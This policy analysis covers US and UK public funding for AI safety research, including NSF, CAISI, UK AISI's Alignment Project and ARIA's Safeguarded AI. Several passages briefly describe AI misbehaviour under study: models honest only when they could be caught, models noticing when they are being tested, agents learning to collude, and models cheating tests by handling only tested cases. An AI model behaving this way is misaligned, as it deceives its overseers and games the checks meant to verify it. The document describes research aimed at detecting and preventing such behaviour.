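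More funding would not necessarily leave the public better informed. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) implies that CAISI had stopped releasing its findings. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials were about to leave for the White House, which could be a serious loss for such a small organisation.

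NSF's budget is even less certain. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that House appropriators backed a 20% cut for 2027, while a Senate draft would raise the budget modestly. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026. Congress had not settled the budget as of early December. A 20% cut would not necessarily reduce funding for safety research, but a small safety programme with few grantees would have few people to defend it.

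Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science in 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). On the day the funding was announced, the president's science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would probably fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

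### Public money beside private money

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in American AI companies at $109 billion in 2024. That figure excludes what companies like Google and Microsoft spend on AI from their own revenue, so total spending on AI development is much higher.

| Spending | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| TRAILS | $4 million |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023–24 | $10 million |
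| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| All NSF spending on AI | More than $700 million |
| Private investment in American AI companies, 2024 | $109 billion |

The first three rows add up to $24 million, though not all of it was spent in the same year. Private investors put in about 4,500 times as much. The safety programme's $10 million would be about 1.4% of the NSF total, which comes from NSF's *Super Intelligence*.

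Private spending on safety is harder to estimate because companies don't publish it, and a project that makes a model more reliable could count as either safety or product development. As a rough illustration, a company with 100 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year, including their computing, would spend $100 million a year, four times the three small federal items combined. The leading developers may well spend more. Philanthropic funding is also large by comparison. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to give about $40 million within five months, twice the planned two-year funding for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

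The federal programmes can't make much difference through size alone, so they would have to fund research that companies and donors neglect, or people whom companies don't employ.

### How to measure what a grant achieved

Counting the papers that came out of a grant, the simplest way to judge it, can overstate its effect because a strong team would probably have published a good deal anyway. Comparing funded teams with rejected applicants also makes grants look more effective than they are, because funders try to pick the best proposals.

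*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) gets around this by using a quirk in how the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards money. The NIH funds most American public research in medicine. Panels of scientists, each covering one field, score the proposals, and the NIH turns each score into a rank within its panel. Separate institutes, which mostly cover particular diseases, then fund proposals roughly in order of rank until their money runs out.

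Suppose two cancer proposals are equally good, but one goes to a panel with an unusually strong batch that year. It might rank in the top 25%, while the other ranks in the top 15% of a weaker batch. If the cancer institute can afford only the top 20%, it funds only the second proposal. Across many such cases, some areas of research get more money than others for reasons that have little to do with how promising they are.

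The researchers then linked grants to scientific papers, and papers to the patents that cited them. They also counted patents that drew on closely related papers, because a grant can help people who never received it. An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. More than half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so evaluating the funding only by its effect on the intended disease would have missed much of the benefit.

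Patents are an imperfect measure, since many are worthless and a few are worth billions. Still, the study shows that public money changed what companies did. No one has shown the same for AI safety grants, and there does not seem to be a comparable study of them.

The effect of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants would be hard to evaluate. The first round had 11 grants, far too few for a statistical study. The research's influence would also be hard to trace, because AI companies seldom patent safety methods and can adopt an idea from a paper without saying so. NSF said the program would succeed if developers of future systems could explain why their systems were safe to deploy and support this with rigorous evidence. But even if developers could do this, the grants might not be the reason.

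A future programme could make the effect easier to measure. If NSF had 40 proposals of about equal quality and money for 20, it could choose which to fund by lottery and follow both groups for five years. Researchers could compare how often developers' safety reports and published methods cite each group. Random selection would make the comparison fair, although the sample would still be small and citations would miss any unacknowledged use.

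### Research that companies neglect

The standard economic argument for public funding is that a company pays the whole cost of a discovery but shares the benefits. If a developer finds a reliable way to detect deception and publishes it, its rivals can use it for free. If it keeps the method secret, other developers' models stay less safe. Either way, companies have reason to do less of this research than would be good for society.

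The argument for government funding is weak for faults that annoy customers, because a company earns money by fixing those itself. It is much stronger for dangers that fall mainly on people other than the company and its customers, and for work whose results are many years away. DARPA (2026) says that AI Forge is meant to complement commercial research, not duplicate it. Granted AI reports that grantees will have to release their inventions as open source, which would make the results available to every developer.

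However, DARPA defined the challenges at a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, which gave the companies a large part in choosing the subjects. The agency also advertises the programme to companies as a way to draw on the "brainpower" of leading universities. The companies' involvement makes them more likely to use the results, but it also makes taxpayers more likely to fund work the companies would have paid for themselves. A fair test of whether this happens would be to ask each company at the start which challenges its staff were already working on.

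Grants also support experts who don't depend on a developer for their salary. Governments need such people to staff testing centres, and courts and legislators need them to explain what a company's safety report leaves out. In 2023 the director of NIST, Laurie Locascio, said that the ability to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy was limited and that TRAILS could help. Most of a university grant typically pays for people, many of them doctoral students, so training may be its most lasting effect. Many of those students will take much higher-paid jobs at AI companies, where they may make the models safer but will no longer be independent.

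### Slow grants and closed models

Critics point out that academic grants move slowly. NSF called for safety proposals in February 2023 and announced the first winners eight months later. A four-year project starting then will finish in late 2027, several generations after the models its researchers planned to study. Methods that depend on the quirks of one chatbot will probably be outdated by then, though mathematical guarantees may still be useful. AI Forge's one-year projects should help, although the programme took more than a year to start.

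Academics can usually query the most advanced models as customers, but they also need access to the weights and the training process, which they lack. Open-weight models are a good substitute for studying some questions. The Action Plan calls these models "essential for academic research" and says the government should encourage them. But results from an open model may not hold for a stronger closed one, and researchers need a developer's cooperation to find out.

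Researchers are also short of computing power. The main public remedy is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computers, data and software. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make it permanent. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, warned that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

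MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that a funding bill passed by the House included $30 million in new money for NAIRR. If one advanced chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $30 million would pay for 12 million hours, enough to run about 1,370 chips for a year. Leading developers train models on 100,000 chips or more. NAIRR can't close that gap, and it has to serve every field that uses AI, not just safety. But 1,370 chips could support many small experiments on open models, and much interpretability research consists of such experiments.

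### Safety research that makes models more capable

A more fundamental objection is that safety research can speed up the development of the systems it is supposed to make safe. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method partly to get AI to do what people want. It also made chatbots far more useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose success set off much of the current AI race, which worries safety researchers.

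Public grants have had a similar effect. NSF says that image-generation work at one of its institutes, at the University of Texas, is key to major Google products and to the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. If so, academic research can reach companies, a step that nobody explained in May 2023. In this case, the research helped companies build better products.

In its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, NSF refused proposals that would make systems safer mainly by improving their ordinary performance, such as their accuracy on standard tasks. A team could not get funding for a more accurate self-driving car by arguing that it would crash less. The rule is sensible, but it depends on reviewers guessing what a method will be good for. They could easily have approved work on training with human feedback, since the method was meant to make systems follow people's wishes.

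NSF's Erwin Gianchandani said that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". That gives people who think AI is advancing too fast a reason to oppose part of the programme, but its sponsors see both more capable and more controllable AI as good for national security.

How much the objection matters depends on what would happen without the grant. A $1 million project that helps safety and capability equally adds very little to a field that receives more than $100 billion of private investment a year, but it adds proportionally much more to safety research, which is a far smaller field. Companies would probably have found most of the capability gains soon anyway. This reasoning is less reassuring for a rare idea as influential as human feedback, because its effect had little to do with how much the research cost.

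Safer models may also lead people to take more risks with them. The Action Plan calls for interpretability and control partly so that the armed forces can use AI where lives are at stake. If a new method halves the rate of dangerous errors but the military then uses the model in four times as many situations, the number of errors doubles. Funders could reduce this risk by also paying for tests to determine when a system should not be used.

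## British government funding for AI safety research

Only one of the seven American institutes announced in May 2023 focused mainly on the risks of AI. The British government has aimed its money more directly at those risks, particularly the danger that advanced models will act against people's wishes. It funds research by staff at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the institute's grants to outsiders, and Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs ambitious research that might fail.

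| What the money pays for | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's testing and research | £120 million on top of its existing budget | The institute, which has recruited over 100 technical staff |
| Systemic safety grants | About £4 million | 20 projects |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly from companies and charities | 60 projects |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Teams that build and apply tools for mathematical proof |

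The £120 million figure comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026). The sums cover different periods, so adding them doesn't give an annual budget.

### Research inside the institute

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test leading models before release, advise the government and do their own research. They published a study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, and helped run Gray Swan's contests on AI agents. They also compare open-weight models with closed ones, and found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap is roughly the time a government has to prepare after a company builds a model with a dangerous ability and before anyone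 can download one like it.

### Grants for the effects on society

The institute announced its first grant scheme at the Seoul summit in 2024, to fund research on what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, banks and power grids. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, puts the grants at up to £200,000 each. Themes included how to stop image-reading models from using a photograph to work out where somebody is, and whether AI agents playing games against each other learn to collude without anyone designing them to.

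A Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyberattacks and misuse. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, proposals should be for research that would not happen without the money. Few funders ask for this so plainly, although applicants have a reason to claim they need the grant.

### The Alignment Project

The institute's largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, funds research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million. In Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough" for the pace of AI development.

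By February 2026, the UK's international coalition had raised its total funding for AI safety research to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, public bodies in Canada and Australia, and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or 21% of the total. The government did not say how much of the total came from British taxpayers.

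Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can get cash for salaries and other costs, Amazon cloud computing credits, and advice from the institute's alignment team. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, so it can stop paying for a project that stalls.

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides the agenda into two problems: how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The institute breaks these into questions for particular disciplines, so that a mathematician or an economist who has never worked on AI can find one to answer.

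More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied for grants from the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets five criteria: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, original and likely to be of practical use, and whether the team can deliver it. The institute shortlisted 101 teams and gave each a "research sponsor", an expert who helped improve the proposal over about four weeks. A panel that did not include the sponsors then assessed the full applications. Sixty teams in eight countries won grants averaging £450,000.

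Each partner could also score applications by its own criteria. This lets OpenAI and Anthropic influence which research on their own models' faults gets funded, but it could also make them more likely to use the results.

One Alignment Project grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, LawZero is building an AI in which one component proposes explanations and another checks them, in language that people can read. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, which creates an apparent conflict of interest even if he had no part in the decision. Another grant funds economists from Yale and MIT who are studying how the rules around an AI system affect its behaviour, including what changes if its designers make it forget things.

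### A project on predicting the outcome of training

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to find out whether developers can predict, and eventually choose, what kind of model their training will produce. In training, a program called an optimiser repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. Many different sets of weights can give similarly low error rates. One set might produce an honest model, and another a model that is honest only when somebody could catch it lying. Developers couldn't tell two such models with the same error rate apart by their training results, and nobody knows in advance which one the optimiser will find.

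Most optimisers work a little like a ball that rolls downhill with friction and stops in whichever valley it reaches. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, developed a frictionless method called Energy Conserving Descent. The ball never gets stuck, but it slows down where errors are low and so spends most of its time there. Its movements follow a known probability distribution, so in principle researchers can calculate how likely it is to end up in each region.

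Suppose the calculation gives a 30% chance that training will produce weights that make the model deceptive. If the researchers could lower that chance to 1% by changing the set-up, they would make deception much less likely before training began. The Stanford team will first test whether the method works at a meaningful scale, and then whether its predictions give them this kind of control.

Even if it does, somebody has to work out which regions contain the deceptive models, and that may be the hardest part. Developers would also have to switch optimisers, and they probably won't unless the new one is about as fast as their current one. If it is faster, they may adopt it for that reason alone, and the grant will also have sped up AI development.

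### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

Tests show only how a system behaved in the situations that testers tried. ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 to get mathematical guarantees that cover every situation within a defined model of the world.

If an AI helped to run an electricity grid, for example, experts would first describe the grid mathematically and write a specification, such as an upper limit on how much the AI may raise the risk of a blackout compared with doing nothing. The AI would then propose a way to run the grid and provide a proof that its plan meets the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof and block the plan if the proof failed. ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

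Nobody would have to trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. However, the guarantee depends on how accurate and complete the experts' description is. If they forgot that one storm can bring down two power lines at once, the proof would not cover such a storm.

ARIA also had a political aim. It hoped that successful demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers.

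### Why the programme changed

In November 2025 the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, cancelled an £18 million competition to choose a team to train specialised AI for this work, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected ordinary models to soon have many of the skills the team was meant to develop, and thought he would probably have chosen no winner if the competition had gone ahead. ARIA moved the money to software for writing and checking proofs. The cancellation was hard on the applicants, but it was better than funding something that companies were about to build anyway.

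Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, wrote in the revised plan of May 2026 that the political aim of timely international agreement on gatekeepers was now less likely to be achieved (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). ARIA had also initially hypothesised that dangerous models might not become openly available, but it later concluded that this was wrong. A gatekeeper at a power company cannot stop a criminal from using a powerful model they have downloaded.

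ARIA therefore dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, worth £22 million in total, which will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

There is some evidence that such proofs work. In an earlier DARPA programme, software with a mathematically proven core withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

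Safeguarded AI has therefore become mainly a programme for protecting society from attacks, including attacks by AI. It no longer aims to establish a general way to make powerful AI safe to use. The project on containing agents could still help prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### What developers have used

Most of the results so far are papers, new staff, funded teams and software still under development. For example, one Safeguarded AI team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

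The clearest cases of developers using publicly funded findings come from UK AISI's own testers. OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their safeguards after the testers broke through them. Other evaluators have also adopted Inspect, the institute's free program for running tests, including METR, which now uses it to measure how long a task AI models can complete.

It is too early to expect the same from the Alignment Project, which announced its grants only in February 2026. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use Safeguarded AI's tools to train their models. A model that learns to write software by passing tests can cheat by handling only the cases in the tests, but a proof has to cover every case. The companies would get better models, which would make the tools more useful.

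Because the institute both tests models and awards grants, its test results should help it choose what research to fund. For example, its testers have found that models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 often consider whether they are being tested. The Alignment Project is funding five researchers at a German institute to study models' ability to detect tests for two years (ELLIS Institute, 2026). If the researchers find a way to reduce the problem, the British institute's testers could use it in their own work.

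### Dependence on companies and on Washington

The institute can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*), and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had to answer questions about it in Parliament. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before the British institute tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given: "Because they’re American companies".

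On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). By December the institute was publishing results on Mythos 5.2, so the interruption seems to have been short, but Britain had no power to end the interruption itself. Losing access would hurt the institute's research as well as its testing, because its staff would have to study older or weaker models.

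Funding also makes the government dependent on AI companies. OpenAI helps to pay for UK AISI's Alignment Project, while UK AISI tests OpenAI's models. The government has also announced that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than the extra £120 million for UK AISI, though the credits cost the companies less than their face value. Ministers now have more to lose from a dispute with either company, although none of this proves that the testers have been lenient.

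ARIA has a similar problem. Its chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep both jobs. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked Narayan what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic.

### Changes of direction and budget

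On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the accompanying partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn toward military and security uses of AI.

Research on models that might escape human control continued after the change. In a letter to Parliament, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", and the Alignment Project opened five months later. The change was a greater threat to research on discrimination. A minister can narrow the institute's remit with an announcement, and researchers whose subject falls outside it may have nowhere else to apply for funding.

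Funding is insecure even for programmes the government favours. When the government announced the 60 alignment grants, it promised a second round that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute was telling applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Universities find it hard to build a research group around funding that may not be renewed.

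The funding is also small compared with the industry's spending. At $1.30 to the pound, £27 million is about $35 million. If a safety researcher at a leading company costs $1 million a year, including computing, that would pay for 35 researchers for a year. The money supports more people in universities, where salaries are lower, and 60 teams can try ideas that no company has chosen to pursue. But if one of those ideas works, testing it on a frontier model will probably cost more than the original grant.
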